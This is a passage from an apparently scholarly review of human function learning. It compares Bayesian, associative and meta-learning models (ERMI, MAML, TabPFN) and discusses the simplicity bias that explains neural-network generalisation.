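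The 2015 Gaussian process model also fails here because it has no periodic kernel. Lucas and colleagues say that adding one with a small weight would be easy and would barely change the other predictions, and they left it out to keep the model simple. EXAM would need a new response rule. The Bayesian framework accommodates the result more easily, but doing so by adding a kernel counts less in its favor than predicting the result would have.

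*Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (Herzog and Goldwater, 2025) describes a case of people continuing a pattern. Participants learned how much of one substance a Martian organism releases after absorbing another. The relationship was V-shaped, with its lowest point at an input of 100. Participants trained on inputs from 80 to 120, where outputs ran from about 10 to 54. The test included inputs from 50 to 75 and from 125 to 150.

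| Way of extrapolating | Answer at 150 | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the V | 120 | 16 |
| Continue as a zigzag that turns every 20 units | 32 | 12 |
| Neither; on average fairly flat | near the training outputs | 43 |

The training data contain a single V, but 12 of the 71 participants treated it as one piece of a repeating zigzag. EXAM would continue the V and ALM would stay near the training outputs, so the two models describe some of the other participants but not these 12. A model fitted to the average of all 71 could easily fail to describe any of them.

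### Rule learners and exemplar learners

Psychologists call people in the first two rows rule learners and those in the last row exemplar learners. McDaniel and colleagues introduced this test in 2014 and found that the difference carried over to new categorisation tasks. It also appears in university biology and chemistry courses, where the two groups did equally well on exam questions about material they had seen, but rule learners did better on questions that applied it to something new.

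Herzog and Goldwater gave 96 people five tasks meant to reveal a learner's strategy, including the V task. People who extrapolated by a rule also tended to find the rule when sorting pairs of shapes (a correlation of .40) and made-up words (.32). In a statistical analysis of all the tasks, strategy and working memory, the capacity to hold several things in mind at once, formed separate components.

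Researchers disagree about whether strategy and working memory are related. McDaniel and colleagues found that people with more working memory were more likely to learn rules, which makes sense if spotting a rule requires comparing several trials. Herzog and Goldwater found almost no correlation (.03) and list at least three earlier papers that also found no link. They are confident that strategy and working memory are distinct but less confident that the two are unrelated, which seems right for a sample of this size.

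If exemplar learners simply remembered fewer trials, a Bayesian account could give everyone the same prior and vary only the number of examples each person retains. Otherwise, people must differ in their priors or in how they learn.

The labels describe how people extrapolate, which is an imperfect guide to what they learned. Said and Fischer argue in *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning* that someone can know the rule and still extrapolate badly. In their first experiment, more than a third of the people labeled exemplar learners showed other signs of having learned the rule. People can also look for a rule without finding it. Of the 44 participants Herzog and Goldwater asked about the shape task, 22 said they had looked for a rule and found it, and 17 said they had looked and failed. A straight continuation of the V also does not prove that someone abstracted a rule during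 training, since EXAM would produce the same answer from stored examples during the test.

Byun found that people change hypotheses abruptly between trials. In *Discontinuities in function learning*, Anderson and Seow (2022) repeated the experiment by McDaniel and colleagues and found that some participants' errors dropped suddenly. The existing models they simulated, which learn by gradual adjustment, did not reproduce these drops. They call the evidence preliminary, but it fits Brehmer's older idea that people first search for the right kind of rule and then set its parameters.

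A Bayesian learner can also switch hypotheses suddenly, because a single surprising output can reverse the odds between two kernels. But an exact learner with perfect memory would need only a handful of error-free trials to recognise a V. Someone who makes large errors for dozens of trials and then abruptly stops making them looks more like a person trying one hypothesis at a time. That strategy would be compatible with the Bayesian description of the problem, but it is neither gradual association nor exact Bayesian updating.

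### Whether a prior can fit anything

Critics of Bayesian psychology object that its models fit data too easily. Jones and Love, in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), criticised attempts to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, and compared them to behaviourism, which also set mental mechanisms aside. Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), argued that researchers can alter priors, likelihoods and the penalties for errors in so many ways that the models become unfalsifiable. They added that these models rarely predict data better than the alternatives. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* similarly argues that some published fits depend on unprincipled choices made after the fact.

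Suppose people are learning one of the 16 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of four inputs. After seeing f(1) = f(2) = 1, they give a probability of 0.37 to f(3) = 1. A prior of 0.37 on the function 1111 and 0.63 on 1100 reproduces this exactly, and changing the two weights would reproduce any other probability. A match with one judgement is therefore no evidence that people have that prior, or any prior.

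Griffiths and several co-authors replied in *How the Bayesians got their beliefs* (2012). They distinguish the Bayesian framework, a way of building models that nobody expects one experiment to refute, from individual models, which make specific predictions that can fail. They also point out that researchers can measure a prior independently. To study how people predict everyday quantities, Griffiths and Tenenbaum had collected estimates of the quantities' actual distributions and derived the model's predictions from them. Bowers and Davis answered that even when a model succeeds, another set of priors and likelihoods would quite likely fit as well.

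The reply works only if the prior stays fixed while the data change. The prior of 0.37 on 1111 and 0.63 on 1100 also implies that after seeing f(3) = 1, people will be certain that f(4) = 1. If they are not, that prior is wrong, however well it matched the first judgement. *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2000) turned this idea into a formal test. It tests a model on data from a different experimental design, whereas cross-validation uses held-back data from the same design. A model that has merely been tuned to the first design should do badly on the second.

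Lucas and colleagues partly carried out the kind of test Busemeyer and Wang proposed. They kept the same weights on the four kinds of function across difficulty, extrapolation, partitioning and the chains in which each person learns from the previous person's answers. It was not a full test because they chose separate settings for mixed relations, which they also used for the chains.

Even partly fixing the prior in advance exposed an error in the mixture of experts. In simulated chains, the model drifted towards rising lines and often passed through a stage with a rising and a falling line at once, as people do but EXAM does not. However, it drifted more slowly than people did. Lucas and colleagues note that a stronger preference for rising lines would speed it up. If they had been free to choose a new prior for the chains, they could have made that change and might never have found the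 mismatch.

Some Bayesian predictions hold for every prior. *Are we really Bayesian?* tested whether people transfer what they have learned to new conditions as a Bayesian would, on a scale where 1 means full transfer. The median score was 0.85 among people who had to interpolate, which was not reliably different from 1, and 0.35 among those who had to extrapolate, which was reliably below 1. The difference between the groups was only marginally significant, but the shortfall in extrapolation shows that data can count against a Bayesian model.

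Some associative theorists would not be satisfied by better-constrained priors. In *Maybe this old dinosaur isn't extinct*, Baetu, Barberia and colleagues (2011) doubt that the Bayesian approach can offer any insight into psychological processes. That doubt is reasonable for exact Bayesian models of function learning, which were never meant to describe processes. But an associative model's built-in assumptions, such as EXAM's straight-line rule, need the same scrutiny as a prior.

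### Bayesian models tuned on behaviour

*More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, August 2026) combines a Bayesian prior with a neural network that can depart from it. Researchers first write down a Bayesian model and use it to generate many small artificial learning problems. They train a transformer on these problems until it makes nearly the same predictions as the Bayesian model. Then they train it further on people's answers, and stop when its predictions for a separate set of answers no longer improve.

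One of their tests was the number game, in which a hidden program produces numbers from 1 to 100 and people judge which others it would produce. Most people shown 60, 80, 10 and 30, for example, would accept 20 and reject 53. The Bayesian model has 5,084 hypotheses, such as "multiples of 10" or "numbers from 50 to 60". Lake and colleagues tuned the network on answers to 178 sets of numbers and tested it on 51 new ones.

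| Model | Correlation with people's answers | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bayesian model | .66 | .302 |
| Bayesian model with its prior refitted to people | .67 | .301 |
| Bayesian model with prior and likelihood refitted | .78 | .166 |
| Network trained on people's answers only | .54 | .221 |
| Network trained on the Bayesian model, then on people | .81 | .153 |

The second row bears on the argument about flexible priors, which may fit old data well. Lake and colleagues fitted the prior probability of each of the 5,084 hypotheses to the data, but the model predicted new answers hardly any better. By log-likelihood, a stricter measure based on the probability a model gives to each answer, it did slightly worse. Freeing only the likelihood, the rule for how probable each number is under each hypothesis, gave about four-fifths of the hybrid network's improvement in log-likelihood.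 However, the resulting model has more than half a million adjustable numbers and is Bayesian only in form.

The original Bayesian model differs from people in how it judges the examples 66 and 78. Up to 100, there are 16 multiples of 6 and 50 even numbers, so if the program picks at random from its set, the two examples are (50/16)² ≈ 10 times as probable under "multiples of 6" as under "even numbers". The model therefore gives "multiples of 6" a posterior probability of 0.53, but most people overlook that hypothesis or find it less compelling. Tuning the model on human answers greatly increased the influence of hypotheses such as "even" and "ends in a particular digit".

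The hybrid also made the best predictions in the three other tasks, which involved logical concepts, simple categories and made-up instructions. In all four tasks, the network trained only on people's answers predicted worst, so the Bayesian starting point improved the predictions even though people depart from it. Lake and colleagues do not present their two stages of training as a theory of how people acquire their biases. None of the tasks asked people to learn a continuous function, so the comparison did not include EXAM or the Gaussian process models.

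## Learning the prior from earlier tasks

Somebody had to write the priors for Lake and colleagues' network and the Gaussian process models, but a learner can also get a prior from earlier problems. A patient who has tried a dozen kinds of sleeping pill has some idea of how the next one will work before taking it. Li and colleagues' participants seem to have learned this way when they practised on ten functions.

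Meta-learning means training on many tasks so that a new task from the same family needs few examples. Each task is a whole learning problem, such as estimating a function from a handful of known points.

### How practice on many tasks becomes a prior

One common form of meta-learning repeats four steps:

1. Draw a task at random from a large collection.
2. Give the network some of the task's inputs with their outputs, and one more input whose output is held out.
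3. Have the network predict the held-out output.
4. Adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce the error, then draw another task.

After training, the network's weights stay fixed. It learns a new task from the examples in its input, which is called in-context learning. Nobody ever gives it a prior or Bayes' rule.

Straight lines show why it ends up behaving as if it had both. Suppose each task is a line whose intercept and slope are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance 1, as in the prior behind the linear kernel. The network sees the output at an input of 1, y₁, and has to predict the output at 2, y₂. To keep the arithmetic short, give it a single weight, w, so that its prediction is wy₁. Its average squared error over all the tasks is

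E[(y₂ − wy₁)²] = E[y₂²] − 2wE[y₁y₂] + w²E[y₁²] = 5 − 6w + 2w²

This is smallest at w = 1.5, where it equals 0.5. Training reaches that value through small corrections. Training on the line y = 2x − 1, which has outputs of 1 and 3, moves w towards 3, while training on y = 2 − x, which has outputs of 1 and 0, moves w towards 0. Over many lines, these corrections balance at 1.5, so after seeing the point (1, 1), the trained network predicts 1.5 at an input of 2. The Bayesian learner with the linear kernel made the same prediction, with a variance of 0.5.

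The network learns its prior from the training tasks. If every training line passed through the origin, the best weight would be 2, and if every line were flat, it would be 1. The same network would then predict 2 or 1 from the same example, depending on which lines it was trained on.

The argument extends to any collection of tasks. Suppose the network gives a probability distribution q for the held-out output y, and its penalty is −log q(y). Among all the tasks that could have produced the examples it has seen, let p be the distribution of the held-out output. The average penalty is then

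E[−log q(y)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The first term, the entropy of p, is uncertainty that no learner can remove. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise, so the network with the lowest possible penalty predicts p. By Bayes' rule, p weights each function by how common it is among the tasks, which is the prior, and by how probable it makes the examples. The review *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes this kind of training as giving a network a prior over tasks.

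This result describes the best possible network, which a real one only approaches. Very rare tasks contribute almost nothing to the average penalty, so training does little to correct mistakes on them. In the example with lines, an output of 100 at an input of 1 is about 70 standard deviations from the mean. The one-weight network would still output the Bayesian answer, 150, because it can only multiply, but a more flexible network could output almost anything.

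### Functions written by a language model

Lucas and colleagues could not count the functions that people meet in everyday life. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues had Claude 2, an early language model from Anthropic, generate a sample of them. They prompted it for pairs of related quantities, such as calorie intake and weight, and then for 20 pairs of values for each. This gave them about 10,000 tasks, many about practice and skill, rainfall and crop yield, or similar subjects. They fitted four kinds of function to each task and labelled it with the kind that fitted best after a penalty for extra parameters.

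| Kind of function | Language model's tasks | Lucas and colleagues' prior |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 75% | 98.8% |
| Exponential | 12% | no separate kind |
| Quadratic | 7% | 1.1% |
| Periodic | 6% | none |
| Other smooth functions | no separate kind | 0.1% |

Most of the lines rose and had intercepts near zero, like the lines on which Kalish's chains of learners usually settled.

Jagadish and colleagues then trained a small transformer to predict each output in a task from the examples before it. They call this ecologically rational meta-learned inference (ERMI), because the network learns to make nearly optimal predictions for an environment meant to resemble everyday life. For function learning, they did not fit any part of the model to people's answers.

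They tested ERMI on five known patterns in human function learning. Four of them show up clearly in its average errors:

| Pattern in people | Error on the easier kind | Error on the harder kind |
|---|---|---|
| Rising lines are easier than falling lines | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Functions that never change direction are easier than those that do | 0.89 | 1.53 |
| Non-cyclic functions are easier than cyclic ones | 1.04 | 1.55 |
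| Interpolation is more accurate than extrapolation | 0.0017 | 0.0022 |

The fifth pattern is that people learn rising lines faster than rising curves. Jagadish and colleagues report that ERMI reproduces this pattern too, but the learning speeds they give compare rising lines with falling lines (13.3 trials against 14.2 to reach the lowest error).

ERMI also reproduces a finding that was hard to explain with EXAM. Kwantes and Neal taught 14 people the line y = 2.2x + 30, which DeLosh's students had also learned, and people again answered too low outside the training range. ERMI's answers were also too low, especially at low inputs, where a bias towards the origin would pull them down.

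The most direct test used an experiment in which 177 people drew curves through 24 scatter plots. In one version the points filled the plot, and in the other they covered only 40% of it, so people had to extrapolate. Jagadish and colleagues compared ERMI with a network trained in the same way on functions drawn from Lucas and colleagues' prior. ERMI came closer to people's curves in both versions, with a mean squared distance of .0171 for interpolation and .0223 for extrapolation, compared with .0256 and .0424 for the other network.

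This comparison may be unfair to the older prior. The scatter plots came from lines, quadratics and cubics, but only about 110 of the 10,000 functions drawn from that prior would be quadratics. An exact Bayesian learner switches to a quadratic given strong enough evidence, however rare quadratics are, but a network trained on so few may never have learned to switch. Some of ERMI's advantage could come from better training on curves instead of a more human prior.

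### Are these tasks a fair sample of experience?

Jagadish and colleagues compared the generated tasks with 60 real data sets and concluded that the mix of functions reflects real regularities. But their method favoured straight lines. From each real data set they kept the input with the highest F-statistic, which measures how well a line predicts the output. The quadratic they fitted, ax² + c, can only turn at x = 0, so a curve that peaks elsewhere might be labelled as another type of function. The 75% figure for lines could easily be too high.

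The prompt also described the task as a function learning experiment for a psychologist, so the language model may have imitated the functions that psychologists use. And a language model is trained on what people write, which differs from what they experience. A driver presses the brake thousands of times a year but rarely writes about it, and this sample counts each relationship about once, however often people encounter it. Whether a line rises or falls also depends partly on which quantity people choose to name, such as the fuel used on a journey or the fuel left.

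The hardest problem is that people wrote the text the language model learned from. If people expect rising lines for some reason unrelated to how often they occur, and describe the world accordingly, ERMI would match their answers just as well. Its success is good evidence that a prior taken from human writing resembles the one people use, but much weaker evidence that people got theirs by adapting to the world, which is the conclusion Jagadish and colleagues favour. Counting relationships in recordings of daily life, without a language model, would test that conclusion better.

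### Putting a prior into the starting weights

ERMI's weights stay fixed on a new task, whereas model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) learns starting weights that the network then adjusts to each new task. To learn them, MAML copies the network, trains the copy briefly on one task, and tests it on further examples of that task. It then adjusts the original network's weights so that the next copy would do better.

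Suppose the tasks are lines through the origin whose slopes have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, and the network's only weight is its estimate of the slope. The best starting weight is 3. The network is then trained on one example, an output of 5 at an input of 1, with an error variance of 1. The prior and the example are equally reliable, so the Bayesian estimate is halfway between them, at 4. If each training step closes half the gap to the example, the network reaches this estimate after one step, then moves to 4.5 after two and 4.75 after three. With enough steps, it ends up close to 5 regardless of its starting weight.

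In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) used MAML to transfer a prior from a Bayesian model to a network. Each task was a formal language, a set of strings defined by a rule such as "one or more copies of AB". They wrote a Bayesian model that favours languages with short definitions, drew many languages from it, and ran MAML on those.

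They then tested the network on 56 other formal languages. A standard network needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian learner to reach the same score, while the network with the distilled prior came close to the Bayesian learner. The network with the distilled prior took at most two and a half minutes per language, and the Bayesian learner took up to seven days.

This speed let McCoy and Griffiths train the network on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, was 19.67, against 19.75 for a standard network. With a small network and one thirty-second of the text, the gap was wider, at 51.2 against 57.4. The largest networks gained little from the prior when they had the least text, even though a prior should matter most when data are scarce. McCoy and Griffiths suggest that a large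 network needs a fair amount of English to adapt a bias it learned from languages so different from English.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that a starting point is not a prior. A prior keeps influencing the answer however long the learner computes, but a starting point's influence can fade with training, and McCoy and Griffiths stopped after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer, it fitted its examples better but predicted new strings worse, much as the slope estimate drifts from 4 to 5.

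They also question the scoring, which considered only the 25 most common strings in each language. In one language, every string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. A learner that had found this rule could match the numbers without limit. After 1,000 examples, each with at most 16 As, the network had a perfect score but could match the numbers only up to 38. After 100,000 examples, it could match them up to 45.

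As the slope example shows, a starting point and a fixed number of steps can together act as a prior. But the proof covers linear regression with Gaussian priors, and MAML did not learn the right number of steps for these languages. Well and colleagues are right that the network did not acquire the Bayesian model's prior in full, but it did gain a useful bias, since it learned common strings from far fewer examples and counted to more than twice the length it had seen.

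*Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (Tenenbaum and McCoy, 2026) examines how starting weights can hold such a bias. Each task was a rule that alternates two numbers, as in "5 42 5 42". A transformer that started from MAML-trained weights matched a new rule perfectly after one update on 100 sequences. When it started from random weights, it scored 0.062 out of 1 after five updates.

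They then took the trained weights for the rule that alternates 1 and 5, added those for 2 and 6, and subtracted those for 2 and 5. This produced a working network for 1 and 6, though no one had trained it on that rule. The method worked much more reliably from MAML starting points than from random or ordinarily pre-trained ones. This suggests that the bias lies partly in the directions in which training moves the weights, with changes to the first number largely separate from changes to the second. It is still unknown whether this structure causes the fast learning or only accompanies it.

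### Learning to combine words

Lake and Baroni (2023) made the best-known case for meta-learning as a model of people in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued that neural networks could not explain why anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". In reply, Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer on 100,000 miniature languages. In each, some invented words stood for coloured circles and others for operations such as "repeat three times". The network had to interpret new combinations of these words from a few examples.

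On a language kept out of training, 25 people answered exactly right 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4% of the time. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistake. Lake and Baroni had put human-like mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people make them, which makes the match less surprising. When trained on correct answers for a standard benchmark, the network handled new words almost perfectly but failed every time on outputs longer than those in training. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that meta-learning alone would not prepare a network for tasks unlike its training tasks.

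*Compositional-ARC* (2025) extended the method to abstract spatial puzzles. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) gave examples in which the original network failed to combine words reliably. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested that network more thoroughly, using 100 random instructions and every assignment of words to colours. Under every assignment, the network got the same 51 instructions right and the same 25 wrong.

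The model was trained on rules that produced between two and eight circles, and it could not learn a rule for repeating something once or nine times. After Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained it without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, though its training still included lengths three and five. They expect people would manage this easily but did not test any.

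The theory of meta-learning predicts these failures. If no training task includes a rule, that rule has a prior probability of zero, and even an ideal Bayesian learner with that prior would reject it. A person who fills in "four times" between three and five must have a prior that covers repetition in general, and training on 100,000 miniature languages did not give the network such a prior.

### A prior made of synthetic tables

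Meta-learning has had its clearest practical success with tables, such as a hospital's records with one row per patient. TabPFN is a transformer that reads a whole table of examples and predicts a missing column for new rows without changing its weights. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the first version trained on millions of artificial tables to approximate Bayesian inference. These tables come from random causal models, in which some columns influence others through randomly chosen functions.

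The first version could handle 1,000 rows and 100 columns. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that, on standard benchmarks, version 2 was the first model of this kind to beat tuned gradient-boosted trees, long the standard method for tables. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the current version, which came out in September 2026 and accepts a million rows and 6,000 columns. Models from the TabPFN-3.5 family rank first on all seven benchmarks in the report. On the TabArena benchmark, the best of these models beat the strongest conventional method in 96% of comparisons.

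Its prior also works for subjects that the artificial tables don't cover. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applied the two latest versions to explosives and similar materials without further training. Prediction took a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit gradient-boosted trees.

The remaining weaknesses appear mostly when new rows differ from the old ones. On a broader benchmark, tuned conventional networks still do best on very large tables and at predicting for later dates or for groups absent from the examples, such as a new hospital. Table size explains part of the gap on new groups and later dates, since TabPFN-3.5 matches the conventional networks there when tables have at most 100,000 rows.

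Prior Labs narrowed these gaps partly by changing the generator to produce more tables with separate groups and very many columns. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists earlier changes, such as the switch from the first version's mixture of causal models and random neural networks to causal models alone. So people still design TabPFN's prior by hand, by writing a program that generates examples. This is much easier than writing a prior whose posterior can be calculated, because the network learns to approximate the posterior.

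### No free lunch for sequences of tasks

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a learner with no bias at all cannot get one from earlier tasks, however many it sees. If the tasks are numbered, each task's number can be treated as an input and the whole function that the task reveals as the output. Learning from earlier tasks is then an ordinary learning problem, so the earlier counting argument applies to it.

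There are 16 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of four inputs. If each task uses one of these functions, a learner might see ten tasks in full and find that the function was constant every time. Any of the 16 functions could still come next, and each would complete exactly one possible sequence of eleven tasks. A learner that gives every sequence equal weight therefore still gives each function a probability of 1/16 of coming next.

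Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to evolution. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. Each day the creatures face one input, and only those that answer correctly survive. If every function is equally common at the start, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Real evolution avoids this because it is biased toward simple mechanisms, which arise more often than complicated ones.

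But the starting bias can be very weak. Suppose a second learner assumes that each task has the same unknown probability c of being a constant function, and is otherwise equally likely to be any of the 16 functions. At first, it treats every value of c from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The table gives the probability it assigns to f(3) = 1 in a new task after seeing f(1) = f(2) = 1.

| Earlier tasks | Equal weight on all sequences | Unknown but shared c |
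|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Ten constant functions | 0.50 | 0.975 |
| Ten functions that were not constant | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The second learner does not rule out any function, and it can learn whether constant functions are common or rare. But without some prior assumption, it cannot learn that the same c applies to the next task.

The theorem therefore shows that experience cannot justify a prior without some starting assumption. Ebtekar and colleagues propose starting with a bias towards short programs, where a program's length depends on what information the learner already has. No computer can carry out that method exactly. The theorem changes little for someone building or using a system like TabPFN, because nobody starts by weighting all sequences of tasks equally. If new tasks come from the same source as the training tasks, good results on held-out tasks are sound evidence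 that the learned prior works.

In practice, the danger is that a new task comes from a different source than the earlier ones. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, use the example of a cannon whose test shots all had speeds between 30 and 60, but which needs a speed of 65 to hit the target. A standard network that learns paths directly from speeds levels off outside the range of the test shots, much as ALM does, and the shot falls short. Their method learns how the path changes from one speed to another, then predicts the path at 65 by applying an increase of 5 to the path at 60. It hits the target because increasing the speed has the same kind of effect above 60 as below it, which the test shots alone could not have established.

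## Which solutions neural networks and language models favour

TabPFN and ERMI got their priors from tasks generated for the purpose. Most neural networks start from random weights, without anyone writing a prior for them, and they still predict well on new cases. An experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2017 made it hard to explain this by saying that networks can represent only fairly simple functions. They replaced the labels on a standard set of photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, with random ones. Common networks still learned nearly all the training labels, although these had no pattern that could help with new images. With the true labels, the same networks fitted the training images and also labelled new ones well.

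Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* why the random-label result rules out an explanation based on support, in which training reaches only a small set of simple functions even though the network can represent almost any function. A network limited in that way could not have learned the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the usual devices for discouraging complicated fits, such as penalties on large weights, and accuracy on new images fell only slightly. The explanation must therefore lie in which of the many perfect fits a network favours.

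Models other than neural networks also behave this way. Wilson points out that a Gaussian process can also fit the photographs perfectly after some labels have changed, and that its accuracy on new images falls steadily as more labels change.

### Random weights already favour simple functions

One proposal is that the preference exists before training starts. A single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, can show how. The unit outputs 1 if b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. The input pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 can stand for inputs 1 to 4 of the 16 functions from the start of the report. If we repeatedly draw b, w₁ and w₂ independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, we can count how often the unit computes each function.

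| Function | Equal weight on functions | Random weights in the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 6.25% | 27.7% |
| 1110 | 6.25% | 1.5% |
| 1101 | 6.25% | 3.5% |
| 1100 | 6.25% | 4.8% |
| Probability that f(3) = 1 after f(1) = f(2) = 1 | 1/2 | 7/9 |

The two constant functions together have 55% of the probability, because many different weights produce them. If b is large, for instance, w₁ and w₂ hardly matter. The unit generalises from two examples almost as strongly as the learner whose prior favoured constants, although nobody gave it that preference. Its support excludes 0110 and 1001, which it cannot produce with any weights, though a network with more units can.

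In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in networks with ten layers of 40 units. The networks had seven inputs of 0 or 1, which gives 128 input patterns and about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions. The researchers drew 100 million sets of random weights and scored each resulting function's complexity by how well its string of 128 outputs compresses. Complex functions came up exponentially less often than simple ones.

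That alone would not make a network likely to learn simple functions, because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. Roughly 2ᴷ functions have complexity K. If each has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If all functions are equally probable instead, the total probability of each level grows roughly as 2ᴷ, and the learner almost always ends up with a complex function.

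Mingard and colleagues tested whether the preference for simplicity, rather than some other property of these networks, explains why they generalise. They varied the strength of the preference in networks built from units with S-shaped activation functions, where larger starting weights weaken it. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 patterns until it made no errors, then tested it on the rest. On simple target functions, the networks with the weaker preference did much worse. A learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training patterns did no better than chance, as the counting argument implies. Even the networks with the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex functions.

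On very complex targets, all the networks did badly.

### What gradient descent adds

Another proposal is that the preference comes from training. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Suppose it fits a line b₀ + b₁x to the single point (1, 1), starting from b₀ = b₁ = 0. At an input of 1, both weights affect the output equally, so every step changes them by the same amount, and both end at 0.5. The line then predicts 1.5 at an input of 2, as did the Bayesian learner with the linear kernel.

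Infinitely many lines pass through (1, 1), and this one has the smallest value of b₀² + b₁². Zhang and colleagues showed that gradient descent finds the smallest-weight fit in linear models generally. But the result depends on where gradient descent starts. From b₀ = 2 and b₁ = 0, the same steps lead to b₀ = 1.5 and b₁ = −0.5, and the prediction at 2 is 0.5.

Deep networks are harder to analyse. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments by Kalimeris and colleagues in which a linear classifier could account for most of a network's predictions early in training. The network learned more complicated structure later.

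Researchers have tested whether good generalisation depends on gradient descent by replacing it with "guess and check", which draws random weights until some fit the training data. Chiang and colleagues found that guessing generalised about as well as gradient descent. But Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in that comparison and found that gradient descent generalised better, especially in wide networks (those with many units per layer).

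In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified problem in which a network recovers a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. They proved that as the network gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than ignoring the data, whereas earlier proofs show that gradient descent does well. As the network gains layers, guess and check improves until it is perfect. The width result covers units whose response to −x is the negative of their response to x, which excludes the rectified linear unit (ReLU), whose output is its input if positive and 0 otherwise.

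Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more encouraging result for ReLU networks. Suppose a network of width w and depth d can reproduce the true function, and we choose at random among all the ways a larger network, of width W and depth D, can fit n examples. The chosen network's error rate on new inputs then shrinks roughly as wdWD/n. This is because the larger network can imitate the smaller one in an enormous number of ways, which together take up far more of the space of possible weights than the fits that generalise badly.

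For example, a network 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep has about 9 million weights. If a smaller network, 10 units wide and 2 layers deep, explains the data, the product wdWD is 10 × 2 × 1,000 × 10, or 200,000. The theorem leaves out constants and logarithms, so these figures only indicate scale. Still, the number of examples needed depends much less on the size of the large network than its number of weights would suggest.

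The two theorems are compatible because Madhow and Wang's guarantee weakens in proportion to width, so for a fixed number of examples it is uninformative about extremely wide networks. Some generalisation evidently doesn't require gradient descent, but gradient descent probably contributes something when networks are very wide.

### Soft preferences and the argument over simplicity

Mingard and colleagues also compared a preference for simple functions with a hard limit, which discarded every function above a chosen complexity. When the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners typically could not fit the training data. Raising the limit above the target's complexity led to more errors for the learner with no preference, but made little difference for the network with the strong simplicity bias.

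This is good evidence for Wilson's case that soft preferences can replace restrictions. Wilson also cites experiments on symmetry. A molecule's properties don't change when it rotates, and a network can be restricted so that it always treats rotated copies the same. A network with only a preference for this symmetry did about as well, and became almost perfectly symmetric after very little data. When the symmetry in the data was only approximate, it did much better than the restricted network.

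Wilson argues that long-established theory covers all of this. If a trained network compresses to C bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √[(C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Suppose a network labels 50,000 training images without error, and δ is 0.05. If the network can be compressed to 1,000 bits, its error rate on new images is at most 8%. At 10,000 bits, the limit is 26%. Recording random labels from ten classes for all 50,000 images takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that has memorised them can't normally be compressed to fewer bits than that. The limit is then above 100%, so the formula correctly guarantees nothing. For a real network with millions of parameters, a bound of this kind put the error on the photographs at no more than 16.6%.

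Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this leaves a gap in the explanation. Classical learning theory limits the size of a whole class of functions, and its guarantees hold however complicated the individual functions are. The new explanations instead rely on the simplicity of the one function that training finds. But the length of a function's description depends on the language used, much as in Goodman's puzzle. Bounds like the one above are tight only if a function with a short description in the chosen language fits the data. They consider this a substantial assumption, hidden by the name "Occam's razor".

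Ebtekar and colleagues similarly argue that any prior counts as a simplicity bias in a language that gives short names to the functions the prior favours. They add that a soft preference prevents overfitting only if it suits the problem. For example, a preference for low-degree polynomials does very badly on a staircase that stays at 0 for inputs from 0 to 9 and then jumps to 10, although the staircase is simple to describe.

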